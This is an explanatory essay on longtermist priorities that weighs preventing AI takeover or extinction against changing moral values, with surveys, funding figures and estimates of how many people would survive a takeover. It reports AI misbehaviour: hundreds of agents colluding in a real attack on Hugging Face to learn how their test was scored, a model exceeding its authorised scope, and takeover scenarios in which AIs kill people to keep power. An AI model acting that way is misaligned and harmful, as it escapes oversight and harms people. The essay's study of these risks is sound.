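# Preventing AI-caused extinction and changing moral values as longtermist priorities

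## What are longtermists comparing?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are the most important, or among the most important, reasons for choosing them. In the post *'Longtermism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the claim that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and "strong longtermism" as the claim that it is *the* key priority. The argument for both claims starts from how long the future could last and how many lives it could contain. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The number of future lives could be far larger if people settle other star systems, or if conscious beings can run on computers ("digital minds").

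People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to work on. Some longtermists prioritise preventing a catastrophe in which AI kills or displaces humanity. Others prioritise changing the moral values that will guide whatever civilisation survives, because a civilisation can last for billions of years and still use that time badly.

### Expected value

The usual measure for comparing such choices is expected value, the average of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. A project that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 50.

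In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply this reasoning to AI. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future lives is 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion), which excludes space settlement and digital minds. They estimate at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse over the coming century, and they suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert one in a hundred such catastrophes. The spending would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10<sup>14</sup> lives, which is worth a billion lives. On these assumptions, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 people, while $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives.

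Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so the one-in-a-hundred figure is a judgement. It would have to be several thousand times too high before bednets were more cost-effective. The calculation also assumes that value is total welfare and that future lives will be well worth living on average, and some longtermists reject one or both assumptions.

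The huge number enters the calculation only if an action's effect lasts. Most effects of most actions fade until the far future is as it would have been anyway, which longtermists call washing out. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they call persistent states, conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. If the world is not yet in either of two such states, and one is much better than the other, changing the odds between them has an effect that does not wash out. The non-existence of humanity is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans are very unlikely to evolve twice. Rule by an AI that can copy itself without limit may be another. Longtermists use the term "lock-in" for civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

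### Extinction, takeover and catastrophe

Discussions of AI risk often run together four different events.

Human extinction is the death of every human being. The extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life also leaves no successor species or thinking machines. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of the value the long-term future could have had, with or without human extinction. The first four rows of this table show how each of the four can happen without the other three, and the remaining rows show mixed cases.

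| Case | Human extinction | End of all Earth-originating intelligent life | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills every human being, and millions of years later another species builds a civilisation as good as ours would have been | Yes | No | No | No |
| Humanity's digital descendants, long after the last biological human, die out with the last stars after a future that went about as well as it could | No | Yes | No | No |
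| AI systems seize control, leave people alive and run the future as well as people would have | No | No | Yes | No |
| A human dictatorship takes over the world, makes poor use of the future and never falls | No | No | No | Yes |
| An AI takes over, creates almost nothing of value and conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems kill everyone and build a lasting but nearly worthless civilisation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
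| An asteroid ends all intelligent life on Earth for good, and with it a promising future | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the examples of the dictatorship and the pandas to show that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. The case of the last stars has to be remote, because if all intelligent life ended this century, every human being would die too.

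"Existential catastrophe" is the hardest of the four terms to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it by the loss of expected value or by the loss of potential. The two losses can differ in size. For example, a civilisation might be capable of a magnificent future but have a 90% chance of squandering it completely. Destroying that civilisation would eliminate all of its potential, but only a tenth of the expected value that would be lost if the magnificent future were certain. The philosopher Toby Ord uses potential, defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his definition and takes "humanity" to include our descendants, which leaves open whether AI systems that displaced us would count as descendants.

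The question matters because the standard story of AI takeover ends with a populated universe. In Greaves and MacAskill's account, a superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds humans in virtually every kind of thinking) seeks resources and tries to remove threats to itself, so it has a motive to eliminate humanity or suppress it permanently. It then settles the stars in pursuit of its goals. The future population could be as large as in any human future, but nearly all of it would be AIs. *The standard case for delaying AI* concludes that the longtermist case against extinction applies better to an asteroid than to a takeover. An asteroid could destroy everything of value, whereas the loss from a takeover depends on what the AIs do afterwards.

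### Value change and trajectory change

Value change is a deliberate shift in the moral values held by people, institutions or AI systems, made for its effect on the far future. A campaign against battery cages counts if its organisers run it because concern for animals today may shape how later generations treat digital minds, but not if they run it only for the sake of hens alive today.

Longtermists have argued over moral circle expansion longer than any other form of moral change. It means extending moral concern to neglected sentient beings. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) worries about beings stranger than animals. One of his examples is a sophisticated, sentient program that mines asteroids, whose suffering powerful people might never consider because it has no facial expressions or other familiar signs of a mind.

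Public moral reflection before irreversible decisions is less partisan. Governments may soon have to decide who may claim other star systems, or what legal rights digital minds have, and some of those decisions could be permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends wide moral discussion beforehand, perhaps with help from AI, so that people are more likely to find better values before anyone locks values in. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls the goal of such work "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

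Another kind of value change is choosing the values of AI systems themselves. The goals or values that developers try to give a system are called its alignment target. Choosing a good target is a separate problem from getting the system to adopt it, since a company could succeed in building an AI that does exactly what it intended, even if what it intended was terrible. MacAskill hopes that advanced AI will be corrigible (willing to let people correct it or switch it off) and also have good, reflective values. Of all the kinds of value change, this one is the closest to preventing AI catastrophe, because the same developers make decisions about both for the same systems.

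Value change is one kind of trajectory change, which is any lasting change in how good the future is if civilisation survives. Trajectory changes also include changes to institutions that leave everyone's moral views unchanged. For instance, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that treaties on digital rights and space resources should lapse unless governments renew them, and that states should temporarily ban the settlement of space. The EA Forum's *Trajectory change* defines the term more broadly, as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, which can include preventing extinction. *Past and future trajectory changes* counts only improvements that are "sticky" and don't come from preventing existential catastrophe. This narrower definition keeps trajectory change separate from extinction prevention, so the two can be compared.

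*Beyond Existential Risk* also expresses that separation as a formula. Let *P* be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and *K* the expected value of the future if none does, counting a catastrophe as zero. Compare an action *x* with a baseline *b* in which one simply wastes the money. The gain from acting is

(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*) *K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>* (*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

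The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the good it does by making catastrophe less likely. The term after it is the trajectory impact, the good it does by improving futures without a catastrophe. Many actions have both. For example, a society with a wider moral circle might treat digital minds better, which raises *K*, and might be less likely to let a cruel regime entrench itself permanently, which raises *P*.

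### How the dispute developed

The comparison began with an argument about how soon humanity settles space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost through delay. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that ten billion people could live around an average star. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay. If the people were simulated rather than biological, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

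Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of welfare, should put safety ahead of faster technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions could change when we begin settling them by years or decades at most, so starting late would lose very little welfare compared with never starting. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be utilitarians' "priority number one, two, three and four".

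Bostrom noted that the argument is weaker for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Such a person has no reason to regret lives that never begin, and would have to weigh safety against faster technological development, which might let people alive today enjoy its benefits. He also assumed that the future lives would be worth living, which he considered a modest assumption.

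He later condensed the conclusion into a rule of thumb he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. According to Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the underlying idea that improving the long-term future amounts to reducing existential risk is popular among longtermists. The rule is simple because it ignores all differences between OK outcomes. A civilisation that narrowly avoids catastrophe and never achieves much counts for as much as one that achieves nearly everything it could.

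The philosopher Nick Beckstead objected in 2013 that the size of the future makes existential risk reduction enormously valuable, but does the same for anything else that improves the whole of the future, even slightly. Making every future century one per cent better is worth as much as raising the probability that those centuries happen at all by one per cent of its current value. Greaves and MacAskill summarise his view as the claim that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. This view adds other ways of improving the future to the comparison, but doesn't establish how they rank against preventing extinction. Preventing extinction is plainly worth more than a change in social norms that makes the future a millionth better, but a small improvement might take far fewer resources to bring about.

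In 2018 Anthis tentatively ranked moral circle expansion above AI alignment, largely because he expected the far future to be worth about zero on average. He called the assumption that it will be very good "tragically unexamined". He had co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to expand the moral circle, and was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He distinguished population risks, which threaten the number of future beings, from quality risks, which threaten how well they live. Quality risks include s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth.

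MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays of 2025 made a more hopeful case for some of the same work. He divided the task into Surviving, the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if civilisation survives, as a share of the best feasible future. These are the *P* and *K* of the formula. He gave work on Flourishing roughly the same priority as work on Surviving, because he thinks we are fairly likely to survive but that the default future would fall far short of the best. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, rejected Maxipok outright, arguing that likely futures do not divide neatly into excellent and worthless ones.

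### How longtermists rank causes

MacAskill makes his case under three headings that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes. Scale is how much better things would be if someone solved the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little other people are doing about it. Tractability is how much progress an extra dollar or year of work would produce.

Neglectedness matters because early work on a problem usually achieves more per dollar than later work. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid figures show how steeply returns can fall. Using their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, they calculate that each $100 spent on NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had found most of the large asteroids near the Earth by 2012, added 500 million lives. Each $100 spent on finding the remaining very large ones would add 300,000. A ranking of causes therefore compares how much good the next dollar would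 do in each, and it can go out of date. When Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety extremely neglected in 2021, they could point to only one major foundation that made it a key focus, spending under $30 million a year on it. They were not sure that their own conclusion would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

Scored this way, the case for changing values is weakest on tractability, as its advocates acknowledge. MacAskill thinks Flourishing has the greater scale and is more neglected, but is probably less tractable. Anthis found the scales similar and moral circle expansion highly neglected, but said the best argument against his position was that technical research may be easier to make progress on than social change.

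Behind those scores lie six premises on which the two rankings part:

- **What a takeover destroys.** The less value there would be in a civilisation run by AIs that had displaced us, the more there is to gain by preventing the takeover.
- **How good the future is by default.** If a surviving civilisation would find its way to a near-best future anyway, efforts to change its values have little to add.
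- **Whether the future could be bad.** The likelier it is that survival leads to suffering on a vast scale, the less survival is worth in itself and the more it matters what the survivors value.
- **Whether it is good to create happy lives.** If people who never exist lose nothing, extinction is still terrible for those who die, but it no longer costs trillions of lives.
- **Whether value changes last.** A moral reform that washes out within a few centuries is worth no more to the far future than any other passing event.
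- **Whether anyone can bring them about.** Even a lasting change is a poor use of money if nobody knows how to cause it on purpose, or how to tell a better set of values from a worse one.

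## Which priority do longtermists put first?

Ten years ago, longtermists mostly worked to prevent human extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, thinks many of them have since turned to dangers humanity would probably survive. Her main example is extreme power concentration, in which a few people use AI to take control over everyone else. She gives no figures for the change, which she noticed among people who have called themselves effective altruists and longtermists for years. She collected explanations for it by talking to people.

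### Explanations for the shift

Some of the explanations are about events. Many longtermists thought that by far the most likely cause of human extinction was a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Humanity could probably recover from a natural disaster that killed nearly everyone, but a misaligned AI might deliberately kill the survivors if they interfered with its goals. A decade ago it seemed possible that AI would never understand human goals at all. Today's language models can work out what a user wants from a short, vague request. When their goals do differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as in Hutchinson's example of a model that cheats because it is trying to complete its task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more researcher may add less.

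The progress Hutchinson describes makes a takeover less likely, but it does not show that a takeover is unlikely, because a system can understand what people want without sharing their aims.

The risk of power concentration also depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize it. If progress took many decades, governments could adapt. Hutchinson thinks progress has been continuous and fairly fast, which may be the pace that makes power concentration most likely. A few people have time to see what is coming and prepare to control it, but governments may not have time to stop them.

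Her other reason based on events is that the US federal government seems to her unusually hostile to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers than longtermists might have expected by the time such powerful AI arrived. People have also suggested to her that the heads of AI companies are hungrier for power than anyone foresaw, but she finds that less convincing.

All of this supports work against power concentration. It has much less bearing on moral values, and none of it is evidence that campaigns to widen the moral circle have become more urgent. The closest link to moral values is through alignment, because the choice of values matters more if developers can reliably give an AI the values they choose.

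Hutchinson also lists influences that could have changed longtermists' priorities without giving them a good reason to change. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the struggle for power within AI companies vivid, even to people who should have expected it. American politics became more tribal, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. The coalition that works on AI safety now includes many people who aren't particularly interested in the very distant future and who find dictatorship a more believable threat than extinction. Longtermists who want to keep those allies have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to talk about dictatorship.

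She is inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more weight than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the people around her. She still finds it hard to believe that much besides extinction can predictably affect the very long run.

### Was there a shift?

Several commenters on the essay doubted parts of this history. Tobias Häberli agreed that longtermists had moved away from extinction over the previous two years, but remembered more discussion of positive visions of the future a decade ago. He thought effective altruists were unusually focused on extinction two or three years before the essay, so some of the recent change may be a return to older habits. Hutchinson had not noticed that earlier trend.

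Tristan Katz suspected that Hutchinson was confusing longtermists with AI safety researchers. Longtermists made up much of the AI safety field when it was small and strange, and it has since attracted people who simply want to avoid a catastrophe. The field could therefore have become less longtermist even if no longtermist had changed their mind. Katz later accepted that posts linked by other commenters were a good amount of evidence that longtermists themselves had changed.

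Jordan Arel speculated that people who work on preventing extinction stopped calling themselves longtermists because the word had become a liability, while people who work on the trajectory of the future kept using it. A commenter called jackva thought the whole trend might be due to what the public finds easiest to understand and support.

Another possibility is that more people have absorbed the argument that a civilisation could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. Hutchinson replied that this argument is old, and recalled the researcher Ben Garfinkel making it in the late 2010s. If longtermists have changed their priorities because more of them have read it, people who had already taken it into account have little reason to change theirs.

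### The summit survey

MacAskill offered some evidence for the shift in a comment on Hutchinson's essay. In February 2026 he surveyed people at the Existential Security Summit, and 16 replied. He asked them to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively in any area, and to rank nine causes. He combined the rankings by Borda count, which gives a cause more points the higher each voter ranks it.

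| Rank | Cause | What the work is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power | Stopping a small group from using AI to dominate everyone else |
| 2 | Misaligned power-seeking AI | Preventing an AI takeover |
| 3 (tie) | AI's impact on epistemics, coordination and decision-making | How AI affects people's ability to find the truth, cooperate and choose well |
| 3 (tie) | Post-AGI governance | Institutions for a world with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks |
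| 5 | Biorisk | Preventing catastrophic pandemics, including engineered ones |
| 6 | AI character | The values and dispositions that AI systems have |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights | The treatment of AI systems that may have morally important interests |
| 8 | Acausal trade | Cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices |
| 9 | Space governance | Rules for settling space and using its resources |

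MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the people who chose to fill in the form were probably not typical. If nine of the 16 had placed power concentration above misaligned AI, that result would be compatible with anything from about a third to three quarters of the wider group doing the same, even if MacAskill had picked the 16 at random. That wider group would be people who attend such summits, who may differ from other longtermists. Although the order of the top two shows very little, the survey does show that some people close to the field no longer treat AI takeover as the obvious first choice.

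The result doesn't put value change first either, because preventing power concentration is a different cause. A law that prevents any one person from commanding an army of AI systems could block a coup without changing anyone's moral views. MacAskill himself classes preventing a permanent dictatorship that would waste most of the future under Surviving. The two causes on his list closest to value change, "AI character" and "AI wellbeing and rights", both finished below misaligned AI. Some work on decision-making might help people reflect on their values, but the survey does not separate that work from the rest.

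Respondents were also choosing where to send one more person, so their answers depend partly on how many people they think each cause already has. Someone could think misaligned AI is the greater danger and still send the next recruit to work on power concentration.

### The debate week

A year earlier, far more people had voted on a question closer to the one in dispute. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) invited users of the EA Forum to debate, from 17 to 23 March, whether "reducing the chance of our extinction" does more good "on the margin" than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Users marked their positions on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement that it does. "On the margin" meant considering where the next talented person or funder with no preference between causes would do the most good.

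A footnote defined "our" as belonging to Earth-originating intelligent life. Tremlett said it would therefore not count as extinction if AI systems killed all humans and then lived good, conscious lives. Under that definition, much of the work on preventing AI takeover belongs to the other side of the debate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said his answer depended on whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction. Tremlett was unsure at first, but later advised people to vote "agree" if they thought preventing a takeover was valuable mainly because it avoided extinction, and "disagree" if they thought it was valuable for another reason, such as keeping the future under democratic control.

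Not all voters followed the footnote. In the comments on *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), William Kiely said the footnote changed the statement's ordinary meaning so much that he ignored it and voted fairly strongly to agree. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the footnote and voted 86% towards "disagree", although he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. He voted this way because he thinks AI risk is almost entirely about how good the future is, even if every human dies. Another user thought Cotton-Barratt had misread the scale. MacAskill also holds that an AI takeover would not end the future.

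Fin Moorhouse argued this point further in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that Tremlett hosted during the week. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction, as the footnote defines it, at much less than 1% this century, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI systems behind. He suspected that most work on existential risk was not aimed at extinction in this sense.

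*Best of*, the organisers' round-up, shows the final vote only as an image, but some individual votes appear beside comments in the discussion thread. More than 50 of those commenters leaned towards improving the futures in which we survive, and about 30 leaned towards preventing extinction. They may not be typical of everyone who voted, because they chose to explain their votes in public. Many in the majority were worried about suffering or the treatment of animals rather than the gap between a good future and the best one.

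Each vote also reflects both what the voter thinks matters and what they think can be done. The commenter Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction, but voted for preventing extinction because he thought improving good futures was much less tractable. Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, had come to think that alignment would be easy and governance hard, and that governments or companies would use obedient AI to lock in a dystopia. Hutchinson reported similar reasoning a year later. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva doubted that the question was worth debating in public, since most work on existential risk serves both aims.

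### Larger surveys

The largest surveys have thousands of respondents but broader questions. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 1,850 effective altruists rated causes on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". In an earlier round of the *EA Survey*, around 3,000 respondents rated global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity clearly higher than other causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global poverty had dominated the first surveys.

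Highly engaged effective altruists prefer longtermist causes, while less engaged ones lean more towards causes that help people alive now, as a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* points out. Averages across the whole movement obscure this difference. Even the highly engaged group's answers don't show which priority longtermists put first. One survey listed reducing risks from AI as a single entry, which could cover a machine takeover, a human dictatorship or a badly chosen alignment target. Someone who rates animal welfare highly may be thinking of the far future, or only of animals alive today.

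### Money and staff

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, a figure that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* repeats. By one estimate, the field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, with technical researchers increasing from 300 to 600 and people in other roles from 100 to 500. Research fellowships expect another 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026.

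Much of the money comes from the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes as the biggest funder in the field "by far". It makes grants in about a dozen areas and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the division of spending partly reflects a few people's judgement.

Much less work is done on power concentration. In his comment on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into power concentration, after adjusting for quality. Applied to the 2025 staff estimate, that ratio would imply the equivalent of 11 to 110 full-time people working on power concentration. This is only a rough illustration, because his guess combines money with labour and nobody has counted the two groups on the same basis.

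There is no comparable figure for value change. The nearest is for farmed animal advocacy, which receives less than $200 million a year worldwide, according to an Animal Advocacy Careers figure that a commenter quoted in Tremlett's discussion thread. Much of that money pays for campaigns to help animals alive today, and nobody has worked out how much goes to changing values for the sake of the far future.

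The people at the summit ranked power concentration first, while their communities spent far more on AI safety. These facts are compatible because a cause can be the best place for the next person without deserving half of the total resources. MacAskill sees the new interest in power concentration partly as a correction to a lopsided division of resources. But the ratio alone does not prove that the division is wrong. Spending 10 times as much on AI takeover could be right if it were a much larger problem or much easier to make progress on.

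MacAskill expects the imbalance to grow, because the public also wants to avoid being killed. In the Tremlett symposium he used the American government's "value of a statistical life", about $10 million, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. He calculated from this figure that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. He doesn't expect governments to spend that much, but he expects more of this demand to turn into funding as the dangers become clearer. He sees hardly any public demand for making good use of resources outside the solar system.

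Christopher Clay replied that the official figure reflects governments' wish to avoid blame more than what the public wants, and noted that governments spend more to save a life in air transport than in disease prevention. Tremlett added that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. These objections count against the trillion-dollar estimate, but MacAskill's comparison depends only on the weaker claim that voters will pay more to stay alive than to improve distant galaxies.

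## If AI displaces humanity, how much of the future is lost?

Longtermists, like most voters, would fear an AI takeover because it could kill them, but in their calculations most of the loss comes later, and its size depends on what the AIs do with the universe. The calculation uses three quantities: the probability of a takeover, the probability that every human then dies, and *v*, the value of an AI-guided future as a share of the value of a human-guided one. A *v* of 0 means the AIs create nothing of value, and a *v* of 1 means their future is as good as ours would have been.

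Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would kill, on average, half of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so the expected toll is 400 million deaths. Suppose also that a human-guided future would contain 10<sup>14</sup> lives, the most cautious figure in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. Only *v* varies in this table.

| *v* | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected long-term loss, in future lives |
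|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 million | 10 trillion |
| 0.5 | 400 million | 5 trillion |
| 0.9 | 400 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 400 million | None |
| 1.2 | 400 million | A gain of 2 trillion |

In every row, a person alive today has a one in twenty chance of dying in a takeover, which is reason enough to want to prevent it. The long-term column ranges from an enormous loss to a large gain. The 400 million deaths would outweigh the long-term effects only if *v* were within 0.004% of 1.

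If AI displaces humanity, the chance that everyone dies has little effect on the longtermist total. A few million survivors on one planet, with no influence over what happens elsewhere, would add very little to the value of a civilisation that spans galaxies. Their survival might still be evidence about *v*, because an AI that spared people might be kinder in other ways too.

### The chance of a takeover

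Published estimates often cover all existential catastrophes without separating out AI takeover. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats 65% to 99% as a reasonable range for Surviving, which leaves a 1% to 35% chance of existential catastrophe this century. The chance of an AI takeover could fall outside that range, because the range includes other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, and excludes any takeover that leads to a valuable future.

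Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, is far more pessimistic. In the Tremlett symposium in March 2025, he put the chance of someone building superintelligence within five years at more than 70%, and the chance of it killing him if they did at about 90%. Together, these estimates imply at least a 63% chance that he will die because of an AI built by 2030.

Colbourn's number is so high because he doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence. He asked how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one indefinitely, since that has never happened before. David Manheim, who shares many of his worries, replied that it could work if the gap in intelligence were small and the less intelligent side had more resources, speed or numbers. Manheim complained that people are hardly trying. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, gave humanity "a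 large minority chance" of aligning superintelligence this century. He therefore thought success less likely than not, but the remaining probability includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century.

These people chose to take part in a debate about existential risk, so their answers are a poor guide to what experts in general think, but they do show how wide the disagreement is. Raising the chance of takeover from 1% to 90% multiplies every figure in the table's last two columns by 90.

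Hutchinson's view that alignment looks more promising than it did a decade ago would lower the estimates. Her view gained support after her essay, when OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Alignment researchers could use thousands of these systems, provided they could tell good results from bad ones, which may be hard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A mistaken alignment result could do harm if developers relied on it.

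The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, counts against her view. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Hutchinson had pointed out that the wrong goals today's models have are usually easy to understand. This goal was easy to understand, but it still led hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on a real company.

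OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It is reassuring that the tests found the problem and that OpenAI held the model back, but a leading developer still couldn't get its newest model to keep to its instructions.

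None of these systems tried to seize lasting control of anything, so the incidents are indirect evidence about takeover. Someone who gave takeover a 10% chance, and who thinks such a year is twice as likely if the world is heading for one, should move to about 18%. By the same reasoning, someone who started at 90% should move to about 95%. The gap between them barely narrows, though after three more such years they would be at about 64% and 99%.

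### Whether people would survive

If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill thinks the chance that the human species will last beyond 2100 is more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. In his replies to Hutchinson's essay, he argues that all of present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. An AI can take power without killing everybody, and it would gain almost nothing by hunting down the rest. So people would survive even if only a few AIs cared about them, and only slightly. The AIs might keep humans alive out of concern or nostalgia, to honour promises made to win human allies, or to use them in experiments.

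Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure through more steps in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he estimated around a 25% chance of human extinction and expected about half of the people now alive to die. He warned that the notes were "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gave a number for each step, so readers can identify which ones they disagree with.

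Greenblatt considers industrial growth the greatest danger. AIs that expanded as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. By keeping people alive, the AIs would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they kept people only as digital copies, they might give up about a trillionth.

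Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be very impatient, or racing each other so fiercely that none could accept the delay, or they might never get round to it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He lowers the remaining 30% to 25% because some AIs would have a strong motive to keep people alive and others might not want to expand quickly.

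He also considers two other ways in which people could die.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | About a 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The AIs want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them | 4% | About an 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
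| Killing people helps the AIs to win power or keep it | 5%, if industrial expansion has not caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll across all takeovers is half of everyone alive. Very few takeovers may have a death toll near that average. Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's essay, found a death rate of around 35% implausible and thought a takeover would kill either under 5% of people or over 95%.

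*But why would the AI kill us?* defends the grimmer view that an AI with no concern for humanity or other sentient life would destroy all the sentient life that began on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, but he puts the chance that they would care at least a little at 85%. A reader who replied to him could not put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" above 10–15%, reasoning that developers who had got far enough with alignment to make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%.

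Another critic, in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about the Earth would give up even a small share of its resources to save it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, if saving the Earth required giving up one galaxy, an AI that valued the Earth slightly and galaxies greatly would take the galaxy, even if it could reach a billion others. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources. He said that people often care in that way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A third commenter thought this reflected a human insensitivity to large numbers, which a superintelligence probably wouldn't share.

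Greenblatt is right that people often make such sacrifices, but the critics can reasonably doubt that an AI would. A language model can learn from human writing that people are reluctant to trade the Earth for a galaxy, but not share that reluctance.

The number of AIs also matters. If thousands of AIs shared power, MacAskill would need only a few of them to care. Colbourn expects a single AI to take over, because the first superintelligence could do decades' worth of thinking before a rival a few hours behind got started. Fin Moorhouse doubted that decades of work by one researcher would be enough to secure its position, and Colbourn replied that he meant decades of strategic planning. If a single AI did take over, everyone's survival would depend on its motives. But competition among many AIs is one of Greenblatt's reasons why a small motive might fail.

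MacAskill and Greenblatt appear to agree that humanity has about a three in four chance, or slightly better, of surviving if AI takes power, but they define AI taking power differently. MacAskill includes gradual changes that people accept, and he thinks that in most cases people would feel fairly comfortable with losing power. Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. He also counts deaths for up to 300 years after the takeover. MacAskill says his argument from cost holds even for hostile takeovers, but he gives no separate estimate for them.

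For people alive today, the difference between these views is hundreds of millions of expected deaths. With a 10% chance of takeover, a death rate of 50% means 400 million expected deaths and a death rate of 90% means 720 million. The difference matters much less to the long-term total. AIs would spare people because doing so would take so little of their resources, and if they spent a billionth on humans, they would still decide what to do with the rest. Greenblatt similarly thinks that learning that extinction was 90% likely after a takeover, rather than 10%, probably shouldn't change what most people do.

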